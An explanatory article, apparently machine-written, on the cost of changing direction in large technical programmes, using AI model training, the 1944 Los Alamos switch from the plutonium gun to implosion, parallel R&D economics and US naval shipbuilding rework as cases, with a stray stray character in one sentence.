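# The cost of changing research direction in AI development programmes, and how managers handle it

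## What a change of direction is and what it costs

A change of direction, or pivot, is a decision to replace a programme's design path, method or main priority after work has begun. People plan large technical programmes, whether to build weapons, ships or AI models, before they know how the work will go. Managers sometimes change direction because the plan turns out to be wrong or something more urgent comes up. The switching cost is the time, money and output lost because of the change itself, in addition to the cost of the new work.

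Much of the cost of changing direction in AI development is compute, the processor time used to train, run and experiment with models. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry.

Most research on pivots concerns start-up companies, and studies differ on how sudden pivots are. Kirtley and O'Mahony (2023), in *What is a pivot?*, followed seven young energy firms through 93 strategic decisions at which a change was possible. The founders usually kept their strategy, and changed it only when new information contradicted or widened their beliefs. When they did change it, they tended to add or drop one element rather than replace the whole strategy. Kirtley and O'Mahony define a pivot as the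 cumulative result of a series of such decisions. Allen, Combs and colleagues found both slow, partial pivots towards a better opportunity and fast, sweeping ones under an internal threat. These findings apply only loosely to a laboratory with thousands of staff.

### Three kinds of change

A programme that takes a new design path keeps its goal but changes its technical solution. Los Alamos, the American wartime weapons laboratory, did this in 1944 when it dropped the gun design for its plutonium bomb in favour of implosion, which a smaller group there had already been pursuing. A programme that makes this kind of change loses whatever fits only the old solution, such as drawings, parts, test data or a half-trained model.

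When a laboratory changes priorities, it moves the same staff and compute to another task without changing its technical solution to the first. Suppose it takes forty researchers off its next model and assigns them to secure its networks. Their work on the model is still sound, and much of it will remain usable. But the model will be finished later, and the researchers will need time to become competent at network security.

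After a halt and restart, work often continues on the same path with something corrected. AI training suits this better than most engineering, because software can save a checkpoint, a stored state of the model from which training can resume. Foreman (2026), in *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, set aside about an hour of a ninety-minute course for keeping a training run going through failures, with checkpoints and automatic restarts among the main tools.

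Returning to a checkpoint doesn't help if the fault was there from the start. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how the team behind SmolLM3, a small open language model, restarted its training after one trillion tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). The model had been doing worse than the team expected, but they didn't know why until that point. According to *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), the cause was a subtle bug in the code that splits the model across processors.

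### Where the cost comes from

Discarded work is the most visible part of the cost. SmolLM3's abandoned training equalled about 9% of the 11 trillion tokens in its final run. Transition time is harder to see on a budget. The programme keeps paying salaries and processor leases while people close down old tasks, wait for decisions, move between teams and set up new tools.

People then have to learn skills for the new work, or relearn skills that faded during a halt. Economists have disagreed about how much an organisation forgets. An influential study of Lockheed's aircraft production found a large effect, but *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) describes a reply to it by Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski. They looked at production costs for two airliners, the McDonnell Douglas MD-80 and the Lockheed L-1011, in the months around strikes. Supervisors and managers had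 filled in for the strikers on the line. Costs rose slightly just before and after each strike, then returned to normal. Once they also allowed for parts shortages, strikes and grounded aircraft (whose owners sometimes claim parts from unfinished planes), forgetting explained much less of the rise in cost. Their Lockheed result is weaker because they had no direct figures for parts shortages there and used a substitute measure.

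The strikes give reason to worry less about short halts in which the people who understand the work stay, but not about halts in which they leave. Staff departures are therefore a separate cost. Specialists hired for the old direction may go elsewhere, taking knowledge that nobody wrote down.

Rework is work that people must do again because it was wrong or because a change made it obsolete. It spreads from one part to others that depend on it, and in shipbuilding one round of rework can set off the next. Fine-tuned AI models depend on their base models in the same way. Developers fine-tune a base model by training it further on narrower data so that it follows instructions or handles a special field. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) points out that when a new base model arrives, they have to repeat the fine-tuning, and so does everyone who had adapted the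 old one to a particular language or trade. The paper's remedy is to subtract the old base model's parameters from those of its fine-tuned version and add the difference to the new base. This worked when the change of base was modest, between versions whose makers had trained them on the same or similar data.

The last component is lost position against rivals, who keep working during the transition. A two-month delay may hardly matter in a programme without competitors, but it may matter a great deal in one where the first to finish takes the customers. This component is the hardest for managers to quantify.

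### Sunk cost and carry-over

Sunk cost is what a programme has already spent and cannot recover. It should not affect the decision, because it is the same whichever direction the programme chooses. *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's guidance on appraising public spending, requires officials to leave sunk costs out and compare only the costs and benefits of decisions still to come. People find this rule hard to follow, and researchers call the habit of investing more in a failing course of action "escalation of commitment".

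Not everything a programme has paid for is sunk, though. Under the same guidance, officials should count the opportunity cost of resources they already own, since they could sell them or use them for something else. Britain had spent £7.5 billion on the HS2 railway by the end of 2019. According to the government's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Transport*, only part of that sum was sunk, because the state might recover the cost of land and property if it cancelled the line. Similarly, a programme cannot recover the months of processor time it has used on an abandoned model, but the next month of processor time is worth whatever the best alternative use would yield.

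Carry-over is the share of earlier results, tools, data or skills that the new path can still use, and it belongs in the decision because it changes how much work lies ahead. Past effort also counts in favour of staying, to the extent that it has reduced the work left on the current path. If a manager says "we have put two years into this and need five more months", only the five months are a reason to continue.

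### A formula for the time to finish

A simple expression puts these quantities together:

T = s + (1 − r)B

Here T is the time to finish after switching, s is the transition time, B is the time the new path would take from scratch, and r is the carry-over, the share of the new path's work that the programme has already done (between 0 and 1). Strictly, only s is a switching cost, and the rest of T is the new work that remains. Relearning lengthens s, and rework in dependent parts lowers r.

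As an invented example, let s be 1 month, r be 0.4 and B be 10 months. Switching now takes 1 + 0.6 × 10 = 7 months. The old path needs 5 more months and has a 50% chance of working. If it fails, the programme still has to switch, for a total of 5 + 7 = 12 months. Staying takes 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 12 = 8.5 months on average, so switching now is 1.5 months faster, even though the old path looks closer to done.

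Suppose the old path needs R more months and has a probability p of success, while the new path takes T months. Staying takes R months, plus a further T months if the old path fails, so the average is R + (1 − p)T. This is less than T only when p is greater than R/T. In the example, R/T is 5/7, so staying is faster on average only if the old path's chance of success is above about 71%.

The answer is sensitive to estimates that nobody can make precisely. Each row after the first changes one assumption of the illustration and keeps the rest the same.

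| Assumption | Switch now (months) | Stay first, average (months) | Staying is faster above |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 7 | 8.5 | 71% |
| Nothing carries over (r = 0) | 11 | 10.5 | 45% |
| The new path takes 15 months from scratch | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| A test after 2 months shows whether the old path will work | 7 | 7 | 50% |

If no work carries over from the old path, staying on it becomes the better choice. Switching also loses its advantage if the new path takes 50% longer than planned, which is a real risk because the team knows the old path's problems in detail and has not yet met those of the new one. The early test saves a month and a half on average, provided that managers act on the result. Managers can use such a test in a stopping rule, a condition set in advance for halting or reconsidering the work.

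The formula leaves out rivals, deadlines and resignations, and it assumes that the new path will succeed. It measures only time, so a quick switch looks fine even if it is ruinously expensive or leads to a worse product. It also holds r constant, although five more months on the old path might produce results that the new one can use, or might drive away the people who could have carried them over. Finally, it gives an average, which is a poor guide for a programme that can survive 7 months but not 12.

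### How an AI programme is organised, and what survives a change

A frontier AI programme, one that builds models near the limit of current capability, trains each model in stages. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, the model learns to predict large amounts of data. The open models in *Olmo 3* (2025) were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained on 100 billion tokens of specialised data, and then on another 50 or 100 billion, depending on the model's size, to learn to handle long documents. Post-training then turns the base model into a usable one. A large part of post-training is now reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training software adjusts it according to a reward. Each task, together with its software setting and scoring rule, is called an RL environment.

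Teams run evaluations and small experiments throughout. The *Olmo 3* developers built a set of tests so that they could choose data and methods on small models before committing to the large one. Hugging Face calls this derisking: a team changes the main recipe only after a test has shown that the change helps, or that it brings some other benefit without doing much harm. A change in pretraining may idle many processors but few people, because the pretraining team can be very small. Hugging Face estimates that two or three people could pretrain a model like Llama 3 today, given enough compute, though post-training and adding languages or media take more.

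Somebody also has to divide the compute among these uses, and the final training run, which produces the released model, gets less than outsiders tend to assume. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% at the Chinese company MiniMax and 12.3% at its competitor Z.ai. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, and models that the companies never released. These estimates cover only three companies, have wide margins of error, and measure dollars rather than calculations performed. The final run took a larger share for SmolLM3, a single small model. *What training a world-class LLM looks like* reports that its experiments and debugging took over 160,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor), a little more than half of what the final run used. The SmolLM3 team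 was building one model from a proven design, while OpenAI's figure covers a whole research programme.

Given this split, a company that abandons a final run wastes a minority of its spending on research compute. Much of the rest bought knowledge, which often carries over to new work, even between companies. Hugging Face notes that the Chinese developer Qwen started from the architecture of Meta's Llama, and Kimi K2 from that of DeepSeek-V3. Teams also tend to keep using datasets, evaluation suites and RL environments after they stop working on the model they built them for.

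Developers can sometimes change a model's design without retraining it from scratch. DeepSeek-AI (2025) did this in *DeepSeek-V3.2* when it replaced its model's attention mechanism, the part that relates each token to earlier ones. The work done by the old mechanism grew with the square of the text's length. The替new design adds a small component, the indexer, which scores the earlier tokens so that the model attends only to the 2,048 that score highest. The developers added the indexer to a checkpoint of the previous model and trained only the indexer, for 2.1 billion tokens, to imitate the old attention pattern. They then switched on the selection and trained the whole model for another 943.7 billion tokens. In the developers' tests, an experimental version performed about as well as its predecessor and cost much less to run on long texts.

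The developers had to repeat the post-training on the new base model. They could reuse the recipe, and for the experimental version they left it unchanged. For the full V3.2 release, the post-training budget exceeded 10% of the cost of pretraining. Part of it went into specialist models for fields such as mathematics and programming, all fine-tuned from the new base checkpoint. As companies put more compute into post-training, a change to the base model makes more work obsolete.

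### Why the cost is hard to measure

To measure the cost of a change of direction, we would have to compare the programme with how it would have gone had it stayed on course, which nobody can observe. One AI project came unusually close to such a comparison. OpenAI Five learned the video game Dota 2 by playing against itself, and beat the world champions in April 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a single ten-month training run during which the game, the code and the network's design kept changing. Instead of restarting after each change, the team converted the old network into one of the new shape that played equally well, and continued training. They did this more than twenty times and called it surgery. One change, to a new version of the game, came eight days before the championship match, too late to restart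 training.

Afterwards the team trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch in the final setting. It needed about 20% of the original's compute and won over 98% of its games against the original's final version. The team says Rerun took two months, so restarting after each of twenty major changes would have stretched the project from 10 months to 40. Berner and colleagues call this comparison naive and say they would probably have made fewer changes. The dates they give for Rerun, 18 May to 12 June 2019, also span less than four weeks, which would reduce the 40 months to about 17.

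Surgery saved a lot of time on either count, but the patched agent levelled off at a lower skill than the fresh one reached, which the team could not have seen without Rerun. Reusing most of the earlier work can also carry over its limitations. Rerun does not show what the team should have done at the outset, because the setting in which it trained was the product of the ten months of changes.

Few programmes have the resources to pursue both the old direction and the new one, so outsiders can only compare programmes that switched with programmes that stayed. The two groups differ from the start, because managers mostly switch when the old direction is already in trouble. If a programme that switched finishes late, both the switch and the earlier trouble contributed to the delay, and accounts seldom separate them. Kleiner and his co-authors had the same difficulty with aircraft, where missing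 parts and forgotten skills both make a plane more expensive.

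## Los Alamos in 1944: from the plutonium gun to implosion

The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, was one of the few programmes with the resources to pursue two directions at once. Its weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, opened in 1943 under the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. In July 1944 the laboratory switched from the gun design to implosion, but only for plutonium, one of the two materials the project was producing for its bombs. It tested the new design successfully a year later.

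The laboratory did not control its deadline, because the bomb had to be ready for production by the time usable quantities of material arrived (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961, *Manhattan District History*). Nobody could plan that supply with confidence. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) recounts how General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, asked its scientists in October 1942 how accurately they knew the amount of material one bomb would need. They thought their estimate was correct within a factor of ten. Groves compared himself to a caterer who has to be ready for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests.

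### The gun and its backup

An atomic bomb brings together enough uranium-235 or plutonium to sustain a chain reaction, in which each atom that splits releases neutrons that split others. In the gun design, an explosive charge fires one piece of the material into another. If stray neutrons start the reaction before the pieces have come together, the bomb fizzles. In the implosion design, explosives surrounding a core of the material crush it. Implosion is much faster, so stray neutrons are less likely to start the reaction too early, but the core has to collapse symmetrically, which nobody had achieved.

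Engineers had years of experience with guns, and the laboratory expected the gun design to work with both uranium and plutonium. According to Lenfle, most of the effort went into the plutonium version, because the scientists knew less about plutonium and a gun that worked for it would need only minor changes for uranium. Oppenheimer and Groves still did not want to depend on one design, so a small group worked on implosion as a backup. An even smaller group studied the "Super", a fusion bomb that Oppenheimer did not expect to be ready during the war.

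Implosion, the backup to the plutonium gun, took few resources at first. *Technical Review to August 1944*, part of the laboratory's official history, lists five original groups in the ordnance division in mid-1943, only one of which worked on implosion. The division's head, the naval officer William Parsons, gave implosion a low priority, and the US Department of Energy describes the early implosion tests as taking place in relative obscurity.

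Los Alamos began building up its implosion programme almost nine months before the failure of the plutonium gun forced the laboratory to rely on it, and for a different reason. In late 1943 the mathematician John von Neumann proposed a much faster implosion, driven by more explosive. This would compress the core so strongly that a bomb would need less material, which could also be less pure. On 28 October the laboratory's governing board decided to strengthen the programme. The shift was slow because the ordnance engineers had organised their work around the gun. Implosion had equal priority with the gun by the end of 1943, according to *Technical Review to August 1944*, and by August 1944 it had four of the ordnance division's eleven groups.

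### The decision of July 1944

The first plutonium that Los Alamos studied came in tiny amounts from a cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator. A reactor exposes plutonium to many more neutrons. Some atoms absorb an extra neutron and become plutonium-240, which often splits spontaneously and releases stray neutrons. The chemist Glenn Seaborg had warned about this. Los Alamos physicists also had reason to expect it from their measurements for a uranium hydride bomb, a project the laboratory later gave low priority.

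In April 1944 the first samples of reactor-made plutonium arrived from Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Their rate of spontaneous fission was five times that of the cyclotron sample. The staff kept measuring until July, and the result held. A gun could not bring the pieces of plutonium together fast enough to prevent stray neutrons from starting the chain reaction too early.

In principle the project could have separated out the plutonium-240, but nobody could have built the additional large plant this required in time. It could have given up on plutonium and relied on uranium, but uranium production was in serious trouble. That left implosion, which *Technical Review to August 1944* called "the only real hope, and from current evidence a not very good one".

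The project stopped work on the plutonium gun on 17 July. The next day Oppenheimer wrote to Groves that the measurements were new and that the scientists might have misinterpreted them. He therefore wanted the laboratory to stop the associated purification work at once, but reversibly. For the next month, it should be able to resume that work without losing more than a month, and no essential staff or equipment should leave the project. This arrangement, which Lenfle quotes from the letter, limited the time the project would lose if the decision was mistaken, and allowed the move to implosion to begin before the doubts were resolved.

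Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory in about two weeks. He took implosion out of the ordnance division and split it between two new divisions. Robert Bacher's division experimented with implosion and designed the bomb, while George Kistiakowsky's developed the explosives. Parsons kept responsibility for overall construction and delivery. New committees coordinated the work.

Two weeks is very quick for a change on this scale. Oppenheimer had the authority to make it and could build on existing implosion groups. The laboratory's weekly colloquium probably helped too. Scientists from every part of the laboratory heard about one another's work there, which is unusual in a secret weapons programme, so many would already have known about the implosion groups' problems.

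The technical work took much longer. On 7 August Groves gave General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, a revised timetable. According to the Department of Energy, he promised implosion weapons in the second quarter of 1945 if experiments went well and, with more certainty, a uranium gun bomb by 1 August 1945. The laboratory froze the implosion design around the end of February 1945. It tested the device on 16 July, about two weeks after the quarter had ended, and it exploded with the force of about 20,000 tons of TNT. The uranium gun bomb destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August, and a plutonium implosion bomb destroyed Nagasaki three days later.

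### What was lost and what carried over

The most direct loss was the plutonium gun. The navy's gun factory had delivered the first specially designed guns in March 1944, a month before the reactor samples arrived. By August the engineers had shown through thorough testing that the gun worked, but it no longer had a use. They had also begun test flights with a model of the bomb.

The chemists lost work too. Light elements in plutonium give off neutrons of their own, so the gun design required plutonium with less than one part per million of some impurities. The laboratory had put up an air-conditioned building to keep out dust. The chemists had nearly reached the required purity when the gun failed and the laboratory turned to implosion, which is fast enough to tolerate more impurities. Some of their work was still useful, since they could now meet the looser standard with simpler techniques.

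Much of the earlier work remained useful after the change to implosion. The gun method, which had failed for plutonium, still produced a uranium weapon. The uranium gun needed a lower velocity than the plutonium gun, and according to *Technical Review to August 1944* its engineers met no new basic difficulties. Measurements of how neutrons behave in plutonium and methods for turning plutonium into metal were useful for either design. The laboratory had ordered IBM calculating machines to work out how much material the gun's oddly shaped assembly would need. When the machines arrived in April 1944, the staff used them to calculate the motion of an implosion, which had been too difficult to do by hand.

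Earlier work was least useful for the central problem of implosion, which was making a sphere collapse evenly. Experience with guns was little help, so the staff had to learn hydrodynamics, shape explosive charges to focus a blast, and find a way to fire many detonators at once. The implosion groups had started on some of this before July, and their experiments had already shown how serious the asymmetry was. Those results were discouraging, but a team starting from nothing would have needed months to get them.

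The effort spent on implosion, the backup to the plutonium gun, is easier to count in groups than in dollars. Implosion occupied one of the ordnance division's five groups in 1943 and four of its eleven a year later. These counts understate the total, because theorists and experimental physicists in other divisions also worked on it. The United States would probably have had an atomic bomb in August 1945 without implosion, because the uranium gun did not depend on it. But Groves's timetable allowed for only one or two more uranium bombs by the end of the year, and the reactors at Hanford, in Washington state, were about to produce plutonium that only an implosion bomb could use. That future plutonium, rather than the money already spent on Hanford, was a good reason to continue.

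### Combining the uranium processes

Natural uranium is less than 1% uranium-235, and separating out that isotope was a huge industrial problem. In early 1944 the project was pursuing two competing methods. One used magnets, and the other, gaseous diffusion, forced uranium gas through barriers. By the spring neither had achieved enough enrichment, so the project lacked the material for its uranium bomb design. Plutonium was about to become available, but the project would have no bomb design for it.

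Project leaders had discarded a third method, thermal diffusion, at the start because it seemed less promising, but the physicist Philip Abelson had gone on developing it for the navy. In June 1944 Oppenheimer suggested to Groves that thermal diffusion could enrich the uranium slightly and feed the product to the other plants for further enrichment. Groves hired an engineering firm to build twenty-one copies of the navy's experimental plant in ninety days, with power from the station that served the gaseous diffusion plant.

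The thermal plant began production in early 1945 and at first fed the electromagnetic plant directly. In February a committee at Oak Ridge concluded that the best order was thermal diffusion, then gaseous diffusion, then electromagnetic separation, and the gaseous plant's performance confirmed this in April. Lenfle thinks the combination very probably saved the uranium path to the bomb.

The enrichment processes could be combined because they all produced uranium at some level of enrichment, so one plant could take another's output without any change to how either worked. The gun and implosion designs could not be combined in this way, so the laboratory had to move people between them instead.

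### The economics of parallel approaches

In the 1950s, economists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that studied the US Air Force's development policy, became interested in why a programme might pay for several designs when it needed only one. *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* (Abernathy and Rosenbloom, 1969) defines a parallel strategy as pursuing two or more distinct approaches to one task at the same time, when success with any of them would be enough. The alternative is to commit to the approach that looks best and try another only if it fails. Parallel work gives managers better information before they choose, keeps their options open and protects them against a bad outcome.

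Each additional path helps less than the one before. If each path independently has a 40% chance of working, the chance that at least one of n paths works is 1 − 0.6ⁿ, which is 40% for one path, 64% for two, 78% for three and 87% for four. The second path adds 24 percentage points, the third 14 and the fourth 9, though each may cost as much as the first. According to Lenfle, RAND's research found that the benefit fell rapidly beyond three or four paths.

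Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, modelled how many development paths to run in parallel. He found the case for parallel work clearest when a programme sought a large technical advance, when it was very uncertain which approach was best, and when prototypes were cheap compared with the whole system. He later illustrated the argument with a fighter aircraft, an example that Scherer (2011) reworks in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Tests then show whether the design is good or poor, with a 40% chance that it is good. A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months to complete, and a poor one needs $100 million and 50 months. The air force completes only one aircraft, and chooses a good design if it has one.

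| Prototypes | Chance of a good design | Average cost ($ million) | Average time (months) | Cost with delay at $1 million a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 40% | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| Two at once | 64% | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| Three at once | 78% | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| Four at once | 87% | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |
| Up to three, one after another | 78% | 80.4 | 65.7 | 146.1 |

Two prototypes are faster and cheaper than one, because the air force is less likely to end up completing a poor design. When Nelson added a cost of $1 million for each month of delay, three prototypes became the best choice.

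Scherer objected that Nelson compared parallel prototypes only with a single attempt. The last row adds the option Nelson left out, which is to build one prototype, test it, and start another if the first is poor. This is the cheapest plan in the table, but it takes 19 months longer than building three prototypes at once. On these figures, the parallel plan is worth its extra cost only if a month of delay costs more than about $540,000. Groves, who feared that Germany would get the bomb first, would have paid far more than that to save a month.

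The example also assumes that the designs succeed or fail independently, although people working on one often learn something useful for another. Scherer points out that trying designs in turn makes more sense if finishing one improves the odds of the next. Parallel work becomes more attractive when teams can learn from each other as they go. Los Alamos benefited from this kind of learning when measurements for the hydride bomb led its physicists to expect plutonium-240.

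Shared causes of failure are a bigger problem for the arithmetic. As an invented example, keep each path's overall chance of success at 40%, but suppose there is a 30% chance of a fault that would defeat every path. The chance that at least one path succeeds is then 57% with two paths, 64% with three and 68% with four, and adding more can never raise it above 70%. Four AI models trained on the same faulty data would be a poor hedge because the same fault could defeat them all.

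When Los Alamos opened, nobody had confirmed that fission released neutrons quickly enough for an efficient explosion. If it did not, the gun and implosion would both have failed, and a third or fourth bomb design would not have helped. One of the laboratory's earliest experiments tested this and found that the delay was negligible. It makes sense to check such shared assumptions before paying for more approaches that depend on them.

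The plutonium gun failed because it assembled the material too slowly. Implosion was a good backup because it was faster, which had been its main advantage from the beginning. If the two designs had assembled the material at similar speeds, plutonium-240 would have ruined both.

### Selecting paths or combining them

In Nelson's model, and in most later work on the subject, parallel development is a choice among solutions known at the start. Lenfle argues that the Manhattan Project went beyond this, because its managers also moved resources between paths, combined processes they had seen as competitors, and added a method they had rejected. He divides the project into a period of pure competition until mid-1944, a period of reorganisation until February 1945, and a final push.

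The uranium plants are his best evidence. The project first compared thermal diffusion with the other enrichment methods, found it inferior and dropped it, as a manager who thinks only of picking a winner would. It became valuable once Oppenheimer asked what it could contribute to the others.

The bomb designs support Lenfle less strongly. Nelson's theory would lead us to expect a backup to take over when the favourite fails, though the uranium gun's survival does not fit a simple contest with one winner. The competition before mid-1944 was also less pure than Lenfle's periods imply, since the governing board had decided in October 1943 to strengthen implosion. That decision probably matters more for other managers than the later reorganisation, because the board made it while the gun still seemed likely to work.

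Lenfle and Loch, in *Lost Roots* (2010), argue that project management later lost this flexibility. The standard method now is to define the goal and the system first, then work in phases, with a decision at the end of each. Early weapons projects could not work this way because when they began, no one knew how to achieve their goals. Lenfle and Loch trace the change to the 1960s, when Robert McNamara's Department of Defense put more emphasis on control. NASA's practices and a new professional body, the Project Management Institute, then helped make the phased method the norm.

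Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called "best practices" for management* quotes passages reporting that experienced project managers in the two authors' seminars reacted with distaste to the project's real history. This is weak evidence, since seminar attendees may not represent their profession and managers can act differently from the views they express. Scherer gives examples of the US military paying for competing aircraft prototypes as late as the 1990s, so parallel development continued in practice. The managers' reaction is better evidence of what the profession teaches than of what every large programme does.

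### How far the case applies

Groves's rule was that if one method was good and another promising, the project should build both, because the war made time more important than money. Lenfle accepts that with more time the managers would probably have done more basic research before development. Nelson recommended doing so in programmes that are not in a hurry.

The budget was just as unusual. In May 1942 the project was considering five ways to produce material for a bomb, and Scherer reports that planners expected each to cost about $100 million. The project took four of them into production. This went well beyond Nelson's advice to run several paths while they are cheap and cut the list as estimates improve. Lenfle argues that the wartime setting doesn't limit his findings, because plentiful resources let managers try many strategies. That is a fair answer if the question is which moves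 are possible, but a manager with an ordinary budget can't judge from it which of them are worth the money.

Lenfle and Loch later accepted part of this objection in *Has Megaproject management lost its way* (2017). They wrote that some successes of the 1940s and 1950s might not be repeatable with the same methods, because huge projects then served national priorities and had fewer interested parties to satisfy.

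People also study the Manhattan Project because it succeeded. Programmes that paid for several designs and got nothing from any of them are less likely to become textbook cases, so one success can't show how often a backup is worth its cost. Nelson used the atomic bomb to illustrate his theory, so the case is not an independent test of it. The case does include some approaches that failed. The project cancelled its centrifuge plant in November 1942 when the method proved intractable, and neither the hydride bomb nor the Super produced a weapon during the war.

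AI developers can copy the early implosion work more easily than the factories. One small group kept working on an alternative at low cost, and managers expanded the work when the evidence improved. Developers can do something similar with the small experiments they run before a large training run. A second full-size run is more like building another separation plant, and few developers could justify one as a precaution.

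## Design changes in two US naval shipbuilding programmes

Los Alamos replaced one bomb design with another in a single decision. Warship designs usually change more gradually, because the navy revises its requirements while the shipyard is still designing or building the ship. Each revision may not look like a change of direction, but together they can cost as much as one. This happened in two American programmes about fifty years apart.

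### The Ingalls claim

In the 1970s Ingalls Shipbuilding, a Mississippi yard owned by Litton Industries, was building amphibious assault ships and destroyers for the US Navy. Both multibillion-dollar programmes ran late and over budget. Ingalls blamed much of the overrun on the Navy's delays and design changes, and claimed $500 million.

The direct cost of a design change is fairly easy to document, because it is the hours and materials spent on new drawings, new parts and removing what the yard has already installed. The knock-on cost is harder to prove. If pipefitters have to wait for a revised drawing, their foreman may send them to another compartment, where they get in the electricians' way. The electricians then take longer, although the wiring design has not changed. In the accounts this looks like ordinary inefficiency, and the customer can reasonably argue that the yard managed its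 workers badly.

Starting in 1976, Kenneth Cooper led the development of a computer simulation to quantify this disruption. He described the simulation in *Naval Ship Production* (1980). According to the System Dynamics Society, a professional body for this type of modelling, it was the first large-scale model of a complex project.

A system dynamics model tracks quantities that build up or run down over time, such as unfinished work, experienced staff and undetected errors, and uses equations to describe how they affect one another. In a dispute of this kind, analysts adjust the model until it reproduces the programme's real history. They then remove the customer's delays and design changes, keep the yard's mistakes, and run the model again. The difference in cost between the two runs is the full cost of the customer's actions. They subtract the direct cost to get the cost of disruption.

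The second run estimates how the programme would have gone without the changes. Nobody can observe that, so the estimate's accuracy depends on the model's equations. Analysts can often fit the same history with different assumptions about, for example, how badly overtime affects people's work, and those assumptions may give quite different answers when the changes are removed from the model.

In June 1978 the Navy settled out of court for $447 million, about 89% of the claim. Cooper wrote that the model was the basis for at least $200–300 million of the payment, or roughly half to two-thirds.

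The settlement is good evidence that the Navy took the claim seriously, but weaker evidence that the simulation was right. Ingalls used the model to support its own case, no court ruled on it, and the published account comes from the man who led the work. The Navy also had other reasons to settle, because arguing over who should pay for the changes had become a substantial burden. The *Naval Ship Procurement Process Study* (1978) describes how claims took managers' time and attention away from the problems of building ships, while public disputes raised doubts about both sides' credibility. The Navy settled with another builder, General Dynamics' Electric Boat division, in the same month.

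### The rework cycle

The Ingalls model introduced the rework cycle, which project modellers still use. In this cycle, people work through a project's tasks at a speed that depends on the number of people and their productivity. They do some tasks wrongly, but managers count these as progress too because they look finished.

The errors stay hidden until somebody checks the work or tries to use it. For example, a draughtsman may put an opening in the wrong place, and nobody notices until a pipe doesn't fit through it months later. By then other people have relied on the faulty drawing, so some of their work is also wrong, even if they did it carefully. Once somebody finds the error, the original task has to be redone, along with everything that depended on it. The people who redo these tasks make mistakes too, so some of the work has to be done yet again.

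If people get 80% of tasks right on every pass, a job of 1,000 tasks has 200 left to redo after the first pass, 40 after the second, 8 after the third, and so on. The total is 1,000 ÷ 0.8 = 1,250 task-efforts, where one task-effort is the work of doing one task once. If design changes cut the share to 60%, the first pass leaves 400 tasks to redo and the total rises to 1,000 ÷ 0.6 = 1,667 task-efforts, which is a third more work for the same ship.

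The same arithmetic can separate the direct cost of a change from the disruption it causes. In this invented example, the customer's changes add 100 tasks to the original 1,000.

| Situation | Correct per pass | Task-efforts | Direct cost of changes | Knock-on cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No changes | 80% | 1,250 | – | – |
| 100 extra tasks, quality unaffected | 80% | 1,375 | 125 | 0 |
| 100 extra tasks, quality falls | 70% | 1,571 | 125 | 196 |
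| 100 extra tasks, quality falls further | 60% | 1,833 | 125 | 458 |

If the customer asks for 10% more work and the changes also reduce quality from 80% to 70%, total effort rises by about 26%, and most of the increase is disruption. A yard that prices each change by its extra tasks alone would be paid for only 125 of the 321 additional task-efforts. The table illustrates the mechanism but does not show how large the effect was at Ingalls, because real tasks differ in size and in how much depends on them.

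Hidden errors also make progress reports unreliable. Suppose the team completes 100 tasks a month for nine months, and its managers report that the original 1,000 tasks are 90% finished before anyone has checked the work. If 80% of the completed tasks were done correctly, the true figure is 72%, and if only 60% were, it is 54%. Managers who believe the report may release staff or start the next phase just before the rework begins.

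### Overtime, new hires and work out of sequence

When the rework arrives, the programme falls behind, and the usual remedies, most obviously overtime, can lower quality further. Suppose a team normally does 100 tasks a week and gets 80 right. With 20% longer hours it does 120, but if tiredness reduces the share it gets right to 65%, only 78 are correct and weekly errors rise from 20 to 42. In this example, overtime helps only if the team still gets more than about 67% of its tasks right.

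Hiring has a similar problem. Suppose a yard has 50 experienced workers who each do one task a week, 80% of them correctly. It adds 25 recruits, who work at half that speed and get half their tasks right, and five of the experienced workers teach them full-time. Correct work rises from 40 tasks a week to about 42, while errors rise from 10 to about 15. The yard is paying 50% more people for 6% more correct work. The recruits will improve, so hiring makes more sense early in a long programme than near its end.

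Yards also do work out of sequence. If the drawings for one compartment are late, the manager can leave people idle or move them to other work that is ready. Moving them looks better that week, but they may install cable trays before anyone has settled the route of the ventilation ducts, and have to remove the trays later.

All three remedies create more rework, which puts the programme further behind and increases the pressure to use them again. The cost of a design change therefore depends partly on how the programme is going when the change is made. A yard with spare time and experienced staff can absorb a change that would seriously disrupt a yard already on overtime.

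### The Constellation frigate

The Navy planned its next frigate programme to avoid much of this. It had Fincantieri Marinette Marine adapt a proven ship, the Italian version of the European multipurpose frigate (FREMM), instead of designing a new one. *Navy Frigate* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes the plan and its problems. The Navy wanted up to 20 Constellation-class frigates over at least two decades, at a combined cost of more than $22 billion.

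Using a parent design saves time because part of it can be reused for the new ship. In a hypothetical case where a new ship would take 50 months to design from scratch, 15 months of work remain if 70% of the parent design still applies, but 35 months remain if only 30% does. The example illustrates how sensitive the plan was to modifications.

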